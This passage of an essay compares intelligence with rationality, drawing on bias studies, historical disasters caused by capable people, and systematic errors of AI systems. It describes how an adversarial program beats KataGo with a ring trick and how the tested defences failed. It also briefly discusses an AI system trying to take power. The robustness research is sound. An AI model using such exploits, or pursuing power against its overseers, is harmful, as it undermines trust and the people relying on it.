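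Their paper partly answers Ritchie's demand for practical results by citing a 2007 study by Wändi Bruine de Bruin and colleagues. In that study, people with lower scores on a test of decision-making reported more bad outcomes in life, even after the researchers allowed for fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The test wasn't the CART, but the result suggests that tests of this kind can measure something that IQ tests don't.

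### Why the estimates differ

Correlations of 0.3 and 0.695 look as if they can't both be right, but they can. Imagine 20 subtests that each correlate 0.3 with ability and only 0.15 with one another. The correlation between ability and the total score is then

(20 × 0.3) / √(20 + 380 × 0.15) ≈ 0.68.

The numerator adds up the 20 subtests' correlations with ability. The denominator is the standard deviation of the total score, which grows slowly because the subtests are only weakly correlated with each other. The 380 is the number of ordered pairs of subtests. Adding the scores averages out what is specific to each subtest and leaves mostly what they share, including ability. The CART's actual correlations will be less uniform than this, but the example shows how a total score can follow ability closely even if no single subtest does.

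Random noise also explains some of the difference. In Burgoyne's data, the conjunction task correlated 0.39 with Raven's Matrices, a test in which people complete visual patterns. Neither test is perfectly reliable, and the standard correction for this raises the correlation to about 0.52, close to the 0.54 correlation between the factors.

The best estimate depends on what one wants to predict. About 0.5 to 0.7 seems reasonable for how well someone will do across many kinds of problem. General ability is a much weaker guide to how well someone will do on one particular kind, such as when an investor decides whether to trust a salesman.

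### What a correlation means for one person

If cognitive ability and rationality both follow a bell curve and the correlation between them is r, people with an IQ of 130, which is two standard deviations above average, would on average be 2r standard deviations above the mean in rationality. Their rationality would vary around that point with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). At r = 0.54, their average is 1.08 and their standard deviation is 0.84. The population mean is therefore 1.28 of their standard deviations below their own average, so about 10 percent of them would be less rational than the average person.

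| Correlation | Chance that her rationality is below average | Chance that it is more than one standard deviation below her ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 26% | 66% |
| 0.54 | 10% | 46% |
| 0.695 | 3% | 29% |

Ritchie would presumably point to the 3 percent. If the CART is a good measure, very intelligent people who are less rational than average are rare. But dysrationalia is a gap between intelligence and rationality, and large gaps are common even at the highest correlation. This is partly because people who are exceptional on one measure are usually less exceptional on any other. It would be odd to diagnose a learning disability in everyone who has an IQ of 130 and only good rationality.

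The table compares people with each other and doesn't show how well any of them reason. Burgoyne's participants solved an average of 0.74 out of ten card problems, while someone who chose two cards at random would solve about 1.7. They also averaged 2.3 correct answers on the seven conjunction problems, where tossing a coin would give 3.5. Careless slips would move scores towards the level of guessing, and scores can fall well below it only if people are drawn to the same wrong answer. A person can be well above average and still make these patterned errors most of the time.

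Even people chosen for their good judgement struggle with some of these tasks. Superforecasters are roughly the top 2 percent of the thousands who took part in forecasting tournaments sponsored by American intelligence agencies. Leech and colleagues describe a task in which people choose the facts they need to judge how strongly a piece of evidence supports a hypothesis. Most forget to ask how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were false. Superforecasters chose a correct pair of facts 41 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for ordinary forecasters and 32 percent for undergraduates.

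### Whether stopping to think is a separate trait

Stanovich's three-part model predicts that people differ both in how readily they question a first answer and in how well they can correct it. The usual measure of this readiness is the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of problems like the bat-and-ball problem. If scores on the test reflected only intelligence, that would be evidence against this part of the model.

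The psychologist Timothy Bates argues that more intelligent people do, broadly, reason less badly. Dolan (2025), in *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots*, reports that Bates analysed how 1,570 identical and fraternal twins in a Brisbane study scored on the reflection test and on tests of vocabulary, numerical reasoning and pattern-finding. Identical twins share nearly all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so if identical twins are more alike on a trait, genes probably contribute to it. Bates found that both reflection and cognitive ability were strongly heritable.

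That alone wouldn't show they were the same thing, since two different traits can both be heritable. The more important result came from comparing three models, which are described in a forum summary with the same title as the paper, *Cognitive rationality is heritable and lies under general cognitive ability*. In the first, reflection is separate from intelligence. In the second, it overlaps with intelligence but adds something of its own. In the third, which fitted best, intelligence accounts for it entirely. Bates told Dolan that the reflection test is "really a great little IQ test".

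This is strong evidence that the reflection test measures something related to intelligence. It is weaker evidence about rationality as a whole, because Bates used a single test with only a few questions, which could easily miss a small separate trait. The test also consists of puzzles, so it provides little evidence about whether people would question a belief they were fond of.

A larger study, *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait* (Meyer, Attali and colleagues, 2024), reached a different conclusion. It brought together Shane Frederick, who had created the reflection test, and Yigal Attali and Maya Bar-Hillel, who had argued that it was just a maths test. To settle their dispute, the researchers gave 4,407 people eight reflection problems and eight ordinary maths problems that were about as hard but had no tempting wrong answer.

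Scores on the two tests correlated 0.75, or 0.88 after a correction for noise. But the reflection problems better predicted almost everything except skill with numbers. They explained 16 percent more of the variation in people's beliefs about topics like evolution and the paranormal, 30 percent more in their choices about risk and delay, and 38 percent more in their performance on trick questions without maths. The result for choices is the least convincing, because the researchers scored them by what good performers on the reflection test had preferred in earlier studies, and those preferences may not be rational.

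Meyer and colleagues then told people which problems they had got wrong and let them try again. The average score rose from 2.7 to 3.9 out of eight. People therefore fixed fewer than a quarter of their mistakes, and they had the means to avoid at least those. The second-chance scores resembled maths scores more closely than the original scores did, and were much worse at predicting how people did on the non-mathematical trick questions. This is what one would expect if the original test partly measured whether people noticed that something was wrong.

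These results contradict Bates less directly than they might seem to, because Meyer and colleagues showed that reflection isn't just mathematical ability, whereas Bates compared it with a broader set of mental tests. Leech and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Toplak, West and Stanovich that comes closer to a direct test. After allowing for IQ and several other measures, the researchers found that the reflection test accounted for a further 11 percent of the variation on other reasoning problems. The tendency to stop and think is probably a real trait, but one that overlaps heavily with intelligence.

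Burgoyne's study suggests that the overlap may arise partly because people who control their attention well also find it easier to resist the obvious answer. Some of its tests measured attention control, for example by having people look away from a flashing asterisk to catch a letter on the other side of the screen. Rationality correlated 0.44 with working memory, but almost none of this link remained once the researchers allowed for attention control. The same adjustment reduced rationality's correlation with fluid intelligence from 0.56 to 0.32.

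### Errors that ability barely reduces

Most of these problems look like test questions, so people know they should be careful. Stanovich and West found that ability helps much less when nothing warns people of the error. One way to remove the warning is to have some people judge how likely it is that the woman is a bank teller, and others judge how likely it is that she is a feminist bank teller. The error then appears only when researchers compare the two groups. Stanovich and West report that, with this design, the conjunction error is largely independent of intelligence among students, as are base-rate neglect and the effects of how a question is framed.

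People usually see only one version of a real decision. Someone who hears that an operation has a 90 percent survival rate doesn't usually also hear it described as having a 10 percent death rate. But these studies could easily have missed a modest benefit of higher ability, because it takes a very large sample to show that an effect is a little smaller in more able people, especially among students who are all fairly able.

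Myside bias, the habit of judging evidence by whether it suits one's own opinion, is the clearest case. Stanovich and West call it virtually independent of intelligence in university samples. In the experiment about banning a dangerous car, participants above the median in ability favoured their own country just as much as those below it. In the 1980s, Perkins found that more intelligent people produced more arguments about an issue, but that intelligence was much less related to how many arguments they produced against their own side.

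Explicit instructions seem to change this. For example, if everything people smoke is healthy, and people smoke cigarettes, it follows that cigarettes are healthy, although that conclusion is false. When experimenters tell people to ignore what they believe and judge only the logic, more intelligent people do this better. But they don't seem much more likely to realise, without being told, that they should set their beliefs aside.

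People are also bad at recognising their own biases. In studies of the "bias blind spot", participants read a description of a bias and rate how prone to it they and other people are. Most rate other people as more prone. *Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot* (West, Meserve and Stanovich, 2012) reports two studies in which people with higher cognitive ability had a blind spot that was just as large and, if anything, slightly larger.

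Ability goes with fewer errors on many tasks, but in these studies it had little to do with how well people avoided the biases. More able people therefore weren't justified in their extra confidence that they were less biased than average. West and colleagues also found that people without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases, so knowing that one is as fallible as everyone else apparently isn't enough to prevent them.

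### Whether ability can make bias worse

The best-known evidence that intelligence can make a bias stronger, rather than just fail to protect against it, is an experiment in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017). The researchers gave 1,111 American adults a table much like the one that could mislead a hospital director. One version showed whether a skin cream helped with a rash. The rash improved in 223 of the 298 patients who used the cream (75 percent) and in 107 of the 128 who didn't (84 percent), so the cream seemed to do harm, even though 223 is the most eye-catching number.

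People who were good with numbers got this right more often. Other participants saw the same figures relabeled as data on whether crime fell in cities that banned carrying concealed handguns. They were more likely to get the answer right when it suited their politics, by about 25 percentage points among those with weak number skills and about 45 among those with strong skills.

Kahan and colleagues call this motivated numeracy. They argue that numerate people look harder and find the flaw in the obvious reading of the table only when that reading is unwelcome. On this account, they use their skill selectively, not to talk themselves into mistakes. This widens the gap between the two political sides without necessarily making anyone less accurate than a person who lacks the skill.

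Later experiments give the stronger claim little support. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson and colleagues, 2021) did not find that the political gap grew with skill. Paul Connor and colleagues tested 746 people in Western Europe with figures about immigration. Participants again read the data to suit their views, but the more numerate were no more polarised. Therese Lind and colleagues gave 1,015 Swedish adults figures on refugees and crime, and found that the more numerate were less biased.

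It is therefore fairly safe to say that people at all levels of ability bend evidence towards their own side, and that intelligence is at best an unreliable protection against this. The idea that clever people do this more than others rests mainly on one American experiment about guns and a small difference in how people rate themselves.

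## Capable people who caused disasters

Laboratory puzzles have low stakes and take a few minutes. The evidence on errors that kill people or lose billions of dollars comes from history, and nobody can rerun history with less intelligent people in charge. Historians can still ask what the people responsible wanted, what they knew, and what else they could have done. Some had terrible aims and achieved much of what they wanted. Others made an error. Still others had only bad options left, often because of their own earlier decisions.

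### Tuchman on folly and Cipolla on stupidity

In *The March of Folly* (1984), the historian Barbara Tuchman distinguishes folly from tyranny, excessive ambition and incompetence. Folly is a policy that goes against the interests of the state or people concerned. Stabenow (2017), in *Why Nations Keep Shooting Themselves in the Foot*, quotes her three tests:

1. People saw at the time, and not merely in hindsight, that the policy was counterproductive.
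2. A feasible alternative existed.
3. A group was responsible, and the policy outlasted any one political lifetime.

The first two tests roughly establish whether the government had the means to avoid the failure. The third excludes dictators such as Stalin, because Tuchman thought misrule by one person was too common and too individual to be worth a general inquiry.

Tuchman's definition of folly leaves it unclear whose interests count, and Naked Capitalism's *A Review of Barbara Tuchman's "The March of Folly"* (2022) calls her idea of self-interest eccentric. A policy can ruin a country and still serve the interests of its leaders, who may then have bad aims but good judgement.

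In his half-joking essay *The Basic Laws of Human Stupidity*, the economic historian Carlo M. Cipolla sorts people by who gains and who loses from their actions.

| | Others gain | Others lose |
|---|---|---|
| The person gains | Intelligent | Bandit |
| The person doesn't gain | Helpless | Stupid |

By Cipolla's definition, a stupid person harms others and gains nothing. He still counts generals who cause huge casualties in return for a medal as bandits, though close to the border with stupidity. He measures the bandit's gain and the victims' losses by each person's own values.

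Cipolla's definition of stupidity does not depend on what the person knew. A driver whose brakes fail without warning harms others and gains nothing, which fits the definition, but few people would call the accident stupid. Cipolla also describes stupid people as unpredictable, whereas systematic stupidity follows a pattern that an observer can learn.

### The defendants at Nuremberg

In November 1945 the Allies put 21 Nazi leaders in the dock at Nuremberg. Many people who attended wondered whether such men could be mentally normal, according to Nuremberg Media's *Nuremberg Patients* (2021). In the International Military Tribunal's *Report of Examination of Defendant Streicher* (1945), psychiatrists unanimously found that even Julius Streicher, who had published a notoriously crude antisemitic newspaper, was sane.

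Gustave Gilbert, an American psychologist at the prison, gave the men a German version of a standard IQ test. They averaged 128, and The Vintage News (2016) reports that only about 2.2 percent of the population scored that high. In the list published by History Room (2021), Hjalmar Schacht, once head of Germany's central bank, scored highest, with 143. Arthur Seyss-Inquart scored 141, Hermann Göring 138, and Streicher, the lowest, 106. The figures are rough because Gilbert used a translated test with American norms, but an error of a few points would hardly matter.

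Seyss-Inquart governed the occupied Netherlands, where the Germans deported and murdered about three quarters of the Jewish population. His part in this was deliberate. Karl Dönitz, who scored 138, forbade his submarine crews to rescue survivors of the ships they sank, an order that Famous Trials lists among the prosecution's main points against him. He complained that politicians had committed the crimes and left men like him to share the blame. Like the commuter who defrauds pensioners, these men were often good at what they were trying to do.

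They made strategic errors too. Joachim von Ribbentrop, the foreign minister, scored 129 and assured Hitler in 1939 that Britain wouldn't fight over Poland. But Hitler made the largest decisions himself, and he died before anyone could test him. So the scores are better evidence about the aims of intelligent people than about their errors.

The Nuremberg defendants' IQ scores show that a high IQ doesn't keep people from serving a monstrous cause. They don't refute Müller and Cannon, who had in mind a machine that also surpasses people at ethical reflection, which IQ tests don't measure. The scores also don't suggest that intelligence makes people wicked, because people who rise to run a ministry or a navy probably score well above average under any government, and Gilbert had no group of Allied ministers for comparison. The court also acquitted three of the 21 defendants, including Schacht,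 who had the highest score.

### Long-Term Capital Management

The partners in Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund based in Connecticut, wanted to make money and keep it. The Congressional Research Service's *Systemic Risk and the Long-Term Capital Management Rescue* (1999) credits the fund's strategy to Nobel-winning economists and legendary Wall Street traders. The economists, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton, shared the 1997 prize for their work on pricing options.

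Many of the fund's trades were bets that two prices would converge. Suppose two almost identical bonds cost $100 and $99, perhaps because one is easier to sell. The fund would buy the cheaper one, borrow and sell the more expensive one, and earn a dollar once the prices met, whether the market had risen or fallen. The gaps were usually tiny, so the fund borrowed heavily to make them worth pursuing.

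*Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), the official inquiry by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, gives the fund's figures. The fund returned about 40 percent in both 1995 and 1996, and a little under 20 percent in 1997. It then gave $2.7 billion back to its investors, leaving $4.8 billion of capital, but apparently kept its positions as large as before. By the end of August 1998 it held over $125 billion in assets, more than 25 times its capital at the start of the year. At 25 to 1, a 4 percent fall in the assets' value wipes out all the capital.

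On 17 August Russia devalued the ruble and suspended payments on some of its debts. Frightened investors around the world moved into the safest and most easily sold assets, and the gaps that LTCM expected to narrow grew wider. The fund lost $1.8 billion that month, which was only about 1.4 percent of its assets but 44 percent of the $4.1 billion in capital it had at the end of July. In September, 14 of the firms that stood to lose most from a collapse put in $3.6 billion in return for 90 percent of the fund.

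LTCM's partners thought they were well diversified, with over 60,000 trades in markets across North America, Europe and Asia. Suppose a fund has 100 bets, each of which typically gains or loses $1 million in a day. If the bets are independent, most gains and losses cancel out, and the typical total is about $10 million. If they all move together, it is $100 million. The Working Group found that LTCM had spread its money across markets but hardly at all across strategies, since most of its trades amounted to the same bet, that gaps would narrow. Its models also underestimated how far its huge positions would move prices when it tried to sell.

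The model was wrong, and borrowed money made the error ruinous. If the fund had kept the $2.7 billion it returned and made the same trades, it would have ended August with about $5 billion instead of $2.3 billion. The partners had an incentive to return the money, because the same profits on less capital meant a higher rate of return.

It is less clear whether they were systematically stupid. Their lenders and rivals used similar models, and the Working Group admits that some of the errors are visible "in retrospect". But risky assets had often fallen together in earlier panics, and the inquiry criticised models built only on very recent prices. The later record of John Meriwether, who founded LTCM, is also some evidence of a pattern. He started another fund that used similar strategies with less borrowing, and it lost about 44 percent in the financial crisis and closed in 2009.

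### Japan's decision for war in 1941

LTCM's partners trusted their models. Japan's leaders, by contrast, attacked the United States in December 1941 even though most of them knew they were almost certain to lose, according to the summary of the Carnegie Council's *Japan 1941* (2013), a conversation with the historian Eri Hotta.

One warning came from the Total War Research Institute, a graduate school under the prime minister. *Initiation of Research on Gaming Simulation in Japan* (Ichikawa, 2007) reconstructs the exercise that the institute's students carried out in August 1941. The 36 players were in their thirties. Most were civil servants, and only six came from the armed forces. They acted as the cabinet of an imaginary government in seven rounds covering August 1941 to October 1942. After each round, a panel of 34 specialists worked out the economic, diplomatic, psychological and military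 consequences of the cabinet's decisions.

On 27 and 28 August the players told the real prime minister, Fumimaro Konoe, and his cabinet that Japan could lose a war against the United States within a few years because its economy was too weak. Hideki Tojo, the army minister, immediately forbade them to disclose this conclusion. He became prime minister in October.

Later accounts make the forecast sound firmer. Shigeru Ishiba writes in *Reflection by Prime Minister* (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, 2025) that the institute and an army research unit both predicted that defeat was inevitable, while Ichikawa describes a tentative report that Japan could lose. Ministers might also have discounted an exercise by junior officials, but some senior commanders were no more hopeful. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, commander of the fleet, expected to "run wild" for six months or a year but had "utterly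 no confidence" about the second and third years (quoted by HistoryNet).

This knowledge had little effect partly because nobody could act on it. In *Japan's Southward Advance and Intelligence in 1941*, the historian Atsushi Moriyama explains that a single dissenting minister could block a cabinet decision and force the whole cabinet to resign. Officials therefore wrote policies vague enough for everyone to accept. The policy of 2 July 1941 called for ending the war in China, advancing south, and dealing with the Soviet Union in the north if circumstances allowed. It also included a declaration that Japan wouldn't shrink from war with Britain and the United States. Most of the army and navy weren't prepared for such a war, and had included the declaration as a bluff to win over the foreign minister.

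Later that month Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. The army and navy had thought they could do this without a decisive confrontation, but the United States froze Japan's assets and in effect cut off its oil. Kijuro Shidehara, a former foreign minister, had warned Konoe that the move might lead to war. Moriyama points out that Shidehara probably had no access to decrypted foreign messages and still understood the situation better than the leaders who did. American officials also misjudged the Japanese telegrams they read, taking Japan's attempts to keep its distance from Germany as proof of a common plan.

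With oil running down, each month of delay made Japan weaker, and by November it seemed to have no way out. Kobayashi (2025), in *The Evaluation of Decision to Wage War Against the United States*, explains the decision to fight with prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions under risk. According to the theory, people often gamble to avoid a certain loss. For example, most would rather take a 90 percent chance of losing $1,000 than lose $900 for sure. For the army, the certain loss was withdrawal from China, which the Americans demanded. Kobayashi concludes that the army couldn't accept this and that the decision for war was therefore inevitable.

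Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, reportedly argued that Japan would perish if it didn't fight and might perish if it did. War would have been a reasonable gamble if avoiding it meant the end of the nation, but giving up China would have ended only the empire. In *A High-Stakes Gamble*, Kingston reports that Hotta thinks Japan could have avoided the war and rejects the claim that the United States cornered it. Hotta has the better case, because Kobayashi explains why the army refused the alternative but doesn't show that there wasn't one. Even if Japan had no way out, its leaders had done much to put it in that position.

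Kingston adds that they kept quiet about their doubts when it mattered. Opposition was dangerous. Ishiba recalls that ultranationalists and young officers had killed three serving prime ministers in the preceding years, and that parliament expelled a member by 296 votes to seven for questioning the war in China. Silence could be safer for each minister and still be disastrous for Japan, so a group can act stupidly even if many of its members see the error.

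A ruler who faces no opposition can fail for lack of knowledge instead. Adam Elkus argues in *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023) that Vladimir Putin planned the 2022 invasion of Ukraine largely alone, while informants, spies and senior officers sent him the reports he wanted to hear. Elkus thinks an AI system trying to take power would face similar trouble, because it too would have to rely on people who might deceive it. His argument is a good reason to doubt stories in which a brilliant planner meets no resistance, but it is less persuasive for a system that can check many reports itself or needs few human helpers.

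### McNamara and Vietnam

Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary from 1961 to 1968, demanded more numbers than almost any official before him. He had taught at Harvard Business School, analysed bombing operations in the Second World War, and become president of the Ford Motor Company.

William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, fought a war of attrition. He hoped to reach a "crossover point" at which his forces killed enemy soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them, so the army counted bodies. The count was unreliable because officers who wanted promotion had a reason to exaggerate it. In a survey by Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, most of the generals who replied said the count was often inflated.

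Even an honest count of enemy dead would have been misleading. In 1967 McNamara's own analysts found that the enemy started most of the fighting, so it could limit its losses by fighting less. North Vietnam's leaders were also prepared to lose far more soldiers than the Americans expected. And the United States was trying to secure a South Vietnamese government that could survive on its own, which a count of enemy dead could not measure. More effort would have done little good, as was also true of Haig and his cavalry concepts if Hamilton was right about him.

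McNamara wrote in *In Retrospect* (1995) that he and his colleagues had been "wrong, terribly wrong". He called it "an error not of values and intentions but of judgment and capabilities". He listed several causes, including that they were ignorant of the region's history and culture, didn't appreciate the power of nationalism, and failed to question basic assumptions. He still argued that people should count what they can, including deaths in a war of attrition. That is reasonable, but the body count seemed relevant because the strategy was attrition, and that strategy was the larger mistake.

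But bad measurement can't be the whole explanation, because McNamara had serious doubts while he was still running the war. By his own account, he told President Lyndon Johnson in December 1965 that the chance of a military solution was perhaps one in three or one in two. The number of American troops in Vietnam rose from about 184,000 at the end of that year to about 486,000 two years later. McNamara mostly kept his doubts from the public. A memoir also lets its author present his failures as honest mistakes, so his claim about good intentions deserves more caution than his admission of bad judgement.

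### What these cases can prove

Tuchman and Cipolla would classify the four cases differently.

| Case | Tuchman's tests | Cipolla's categories |
|---|---|---|
| Nuremberg defendants | Mainly tyranny, which she treats separately | Bandits while they profited from their crimes |
| LTCM | Not a government, and few insiders saw the danger in time | Stupid: the partners lost heavily, and so did others |
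| Japan in 1941 | Folly, if one counts the decade of expansion that led to the war | Stupid: Japan ruined itself and much of Asia |
| Vietnam | Folly, and one of the main cases in her book | Stupid: enormous losses and no gain |

Cipolla's verdicts depend on how things turned out. If Japan had won, he would have had to call its leaders bandits, even though they would have made the same decision with the same information. Tuchman's first test avoids this problem because it is based on what people knew beforehand.

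LTCM shows that brilliant people can make a ruinous error in their own field, and Seyss-Inquart shows that high cognitive ability doesn't guarantee decent aims. These are single cases, so they don't show how often such things happen or whether ability makes them more or less likely.

Cipolla joked, without data, that he had found the same proportion of stupid people among Nobel laureates as among everyone else. He could have cited Kary Mullis, who won the 1993 chemistry prize for inventing a way to copy DNA, but also denied that HIV causes AIDS and defended astrology. Mullis's case shows that a great scientist can hold crank beliefs outside his field. Finding out whether laureates are especially prone to such beliefs would also require counting those with ordinary opinions, who attract much less attention.

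Famous disasters are an even more misleading sample, because historians pick them for their outcome and able people hold most of the powerful jobs. Suppose 900 of 1,000 leaders are very able, and 2 percent of those 900 cause a disaster, compared with 4 percent of the other 100. The very able leaders would cause 18 of the 22 disasters, so a book about all 22 would be mostly about very able people, even though they were half as likely as the others to cause one.

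Hindsight also makes errors look more obvious than they were. In a 1975 experiment by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, people read about an obscure nineteenth-century war and judged how likely each outcome had been. Those who knew how it ended rated that outcome as more likely, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know. Documents from the time only partly correct for this, because almost every major plan in a large government has critics who predict it will fail, and historians remember the warnings that proved right. A warning is stronger evidence of avoidable error if the leaders believed it, as many of Japan's did.

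A fair estimate of how often capable leaders cause disasters would need a list of their major decisions, including those that did not end in disaster. McNamara would appear on it more than once. In October 1962 he was among the advisers who helped President John F. Kennedy get through the Cuban missile crisis without a nuclear war, though he later said that luck had prevented one.

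## Whether the errors of capable AI systems form a pattern

AI researchers, unlike historians, can give a system the same task a thousand times and see whether it fails the same way each time, in different ways, or only when some detail changes.

### Go programs that overlook a ring

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and each tries to control more of the board. A connected group of stones survives as long as it touches at least one empty point, which players call a liberty. The opponent captures the group by filling its last liberty.

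The free program KataGo plays Go far better than any human. It uses a neural network to evaluate positions and a search to explore possible continuations. It gets stronger with more "visits", which are roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo's best network in 2022 was already much stronger than the best professionals.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program only to beat KataGo. During training, it played against a frozen copy of KataGo and used that copy's network to predict its replies. This took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The program won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 72 percent of 50 games at ten million visits, a setting at which KataGo needs over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

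Human amateurs easily beat the attacker, but it beats KataGo with a single trick. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the trick as simple enough for an amateur to copy. The attacker builds a small group, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them. For most of the game it estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent, and it often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring.

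Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among the researchers, learned the trick by studying the attacker's games. Playing on a public server without a computer's help, Pelrine won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would beat practically anyone.

David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that the network estimates a group's safety using a method that works only locally. In his account, it roughly follows the group's stones in each direction and adds up the liberties until it reaches the end. A ring has no end, so the network may count the same liberties repeatedly and rate the group as very safe. Large rings are rare in normal games, so training would do little to correct the mistake. Wang and colleagues found some support for a specific fault of this kind. When they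 compared a ring with a nearly identical position in which one stone broke it, the network's internal activity differed strongly in only a few places.

### Attempts to fix the flaw

People can easily teach a beginner to watch out for the ring. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences for superhuman Go programs by training new attackers against each.

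KataGo's developers had already tried the first. From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's practice games, at first eight in every 10,000, began from positions in which a player was setting up a ring. For the second, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the third, they built a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, and Wu had thought this design might explain the local counting.

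| Defence | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022 network) | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| Practice on ring positions (December 2023 network) | New ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same network | New ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Same network | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| More practice (May 2024 network) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
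| Vision transformer | Ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27 percent figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research institute FAR.AI. In the two-stone gift, KataGo gives away two stones and then can't capture one in return, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. KataGo had trained under this rule, and the gift would have gained it nothing even without the rule.

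Each defence worked well against the attacks it had trained on. The December 2023 network, for instance, never lost to the original attacker. But each defence failed against a new attacker, which usually won with another version of the ring. To people, these versions look almost the same and are about equally easy to defend against. KataGo seems to have learned to recognise particular rings without learning what makes a ring dangerous.

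The transformer's losses are evidence against Wu's idea that convolutional networks cause the problem. Tseng and colleagues think the likelier cause is that these programs learn by playing against themselves, since an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it. They also suggest that a much larger and more varied collection of attacks might eventually fix the problem, because training KataGo to resist a known attack takes little computing power. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as the defence.

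It isn't clear whether today's KataGo still has the flaw. KataGo's training site announced stronger networks in March and April 2026, but the announcements don't cover how these networks handle rings. The May 2024 network was also much stronger than its predecessors and still lost, so strength alone is weak evidence that the flaw is gone.

These games are a clear exception to Yudkowsky and Soares's idea that a weaker player can't foresee a much stronger player's mistakes. KataGo is much further ahead of Pelrine than Carlsen is of most chess players, yet Pelrine could predict its mistake dozens of moves in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly reply that KataGo isn't efficient relative to people in positions with rings. But nobody could have worked that out from its results against professionals. People had played against KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody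 had used the trick before an automated search found it.

KataGo's error has a pattern, but it is less clear whether KataGo had the means to avoid it. Its network doesn't change between games, so it can't learn from a loss, and it often misses the danger even with an enormous search. KataGo is a bit like Haig as Hamilton describes him, very experienced but with no concept for the situation in front of him.

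### A family puzzle with different numbers

KataGo plays only Go, and it had an opponent who was trying to fool it. Language models sometimes make consistent errors on ordinary questions that nobody designed to mislead them.

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, tested models with a puzzle they call "Alice in Wonderland". Alice has three brothers and six sisters. How many sisters does her brother have? The answer is seven, because Alice is also his sister. The researchers made four versions that differed only in the numbers, and gave each version to each model at least 30 times.

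Many models almost never got it right. The best ordinary language models were GPT-4o, which averaged 59 percent, Claude 3 Opus (51 percent) and GPT-4 (48 percent). GPT-4 was right nearly every time on one version and wrong nearly every time on another, so its average doesn't reflect random guessing. It showed the same pattern when the researchers asked it to think carefully first.

To check whether the models could handle family relations and addition, the researchers asked easier questions about the same family, such as how many siblings Alice has or how many girls there are in total. The second question has the same answer as the original puzzle. Models that had almost always failed the puzzle did well on these questions, and the large differences between versions mostly disappeared.

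This is a better example of systematic stupidity than KataGo's failure, if we judge the models by the task. GPT-4 made the same mistake almost every time on one version of the puzzle, which is a pattern. It solved versions with other numbers, so it seems to have had the ability it needed. Nezhurina and colleagues don't explain why particular numbers caused trouble, and four versions are too few to guess the reason.

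Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out about a month after the researchers published the puzzle. It solved nearly all the original versions, but did much worse on a similar, unpublished puzzle about Alice and a brother called Bob. The researchers suspect the original puzzle had leaked into its training data. To test whether a leak could have this effect, they trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of the puzzle. It went from getting almost no answers right to getting nearly all of them right, but still failed on the puzzle with Bob. So a leak could explain Claude's results, but the experiment can't show that there was one.

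Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, did better. The researchers tested them on six versions of the problem, with male and female friends in place of the brothers and sisters.

| Model | Competition-style maths (MATH-500) | Friends puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 89% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97% | 59% |
| o1-mini | 90% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 94% | 0.3% |

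The last model solved 94 percent of a set of hard maths problems but almost never worked out how many friends someone had. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini did better than the models in the table, scoring above 70 percent across the friends puzzle and two harder ones. Changing the numbers in the puzzles made little difference to their scores.

The newest models in this study date from 2025, so it can't show how Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra would do. They would probably solve the original puzzle, which has been public for over two years. But in the car-wash tests, models from 2026 still sometimes missed an obvious fact in a simple question.

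### Human biases in language models

Language models make some of the same errors as people. One is omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from doing something as worse than equal harm from doing nothing. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder tested for it in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025). They gave 22 dilemmas to several models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. In dilemmas where breaking a moral rule would produce a better result, the models favoured doing nothing even more strongly than people did.

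A preference for inaction isn't necessarily a mistake, since someone who thinks that certain acts are wrong whatever their results has a reason for it. But in a second study, the researchers also reversed the questions, and most models tended to answer "no" either way. For example, a model might answer "no" when a nurse asks whether she should report a colleague, and "no" again when she asks whether she should keep quiet. These answers contradict each other whatever one's moral views are. The people in the study showed no such preference for "no".

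Cheung and colleagues then compared models before and after developers trained them to work as chatbots. The biases probably came from this later training. So a model can have an error that looks human without having copied it from human writing, and developers may be able to remove the error by changing how they train the model.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

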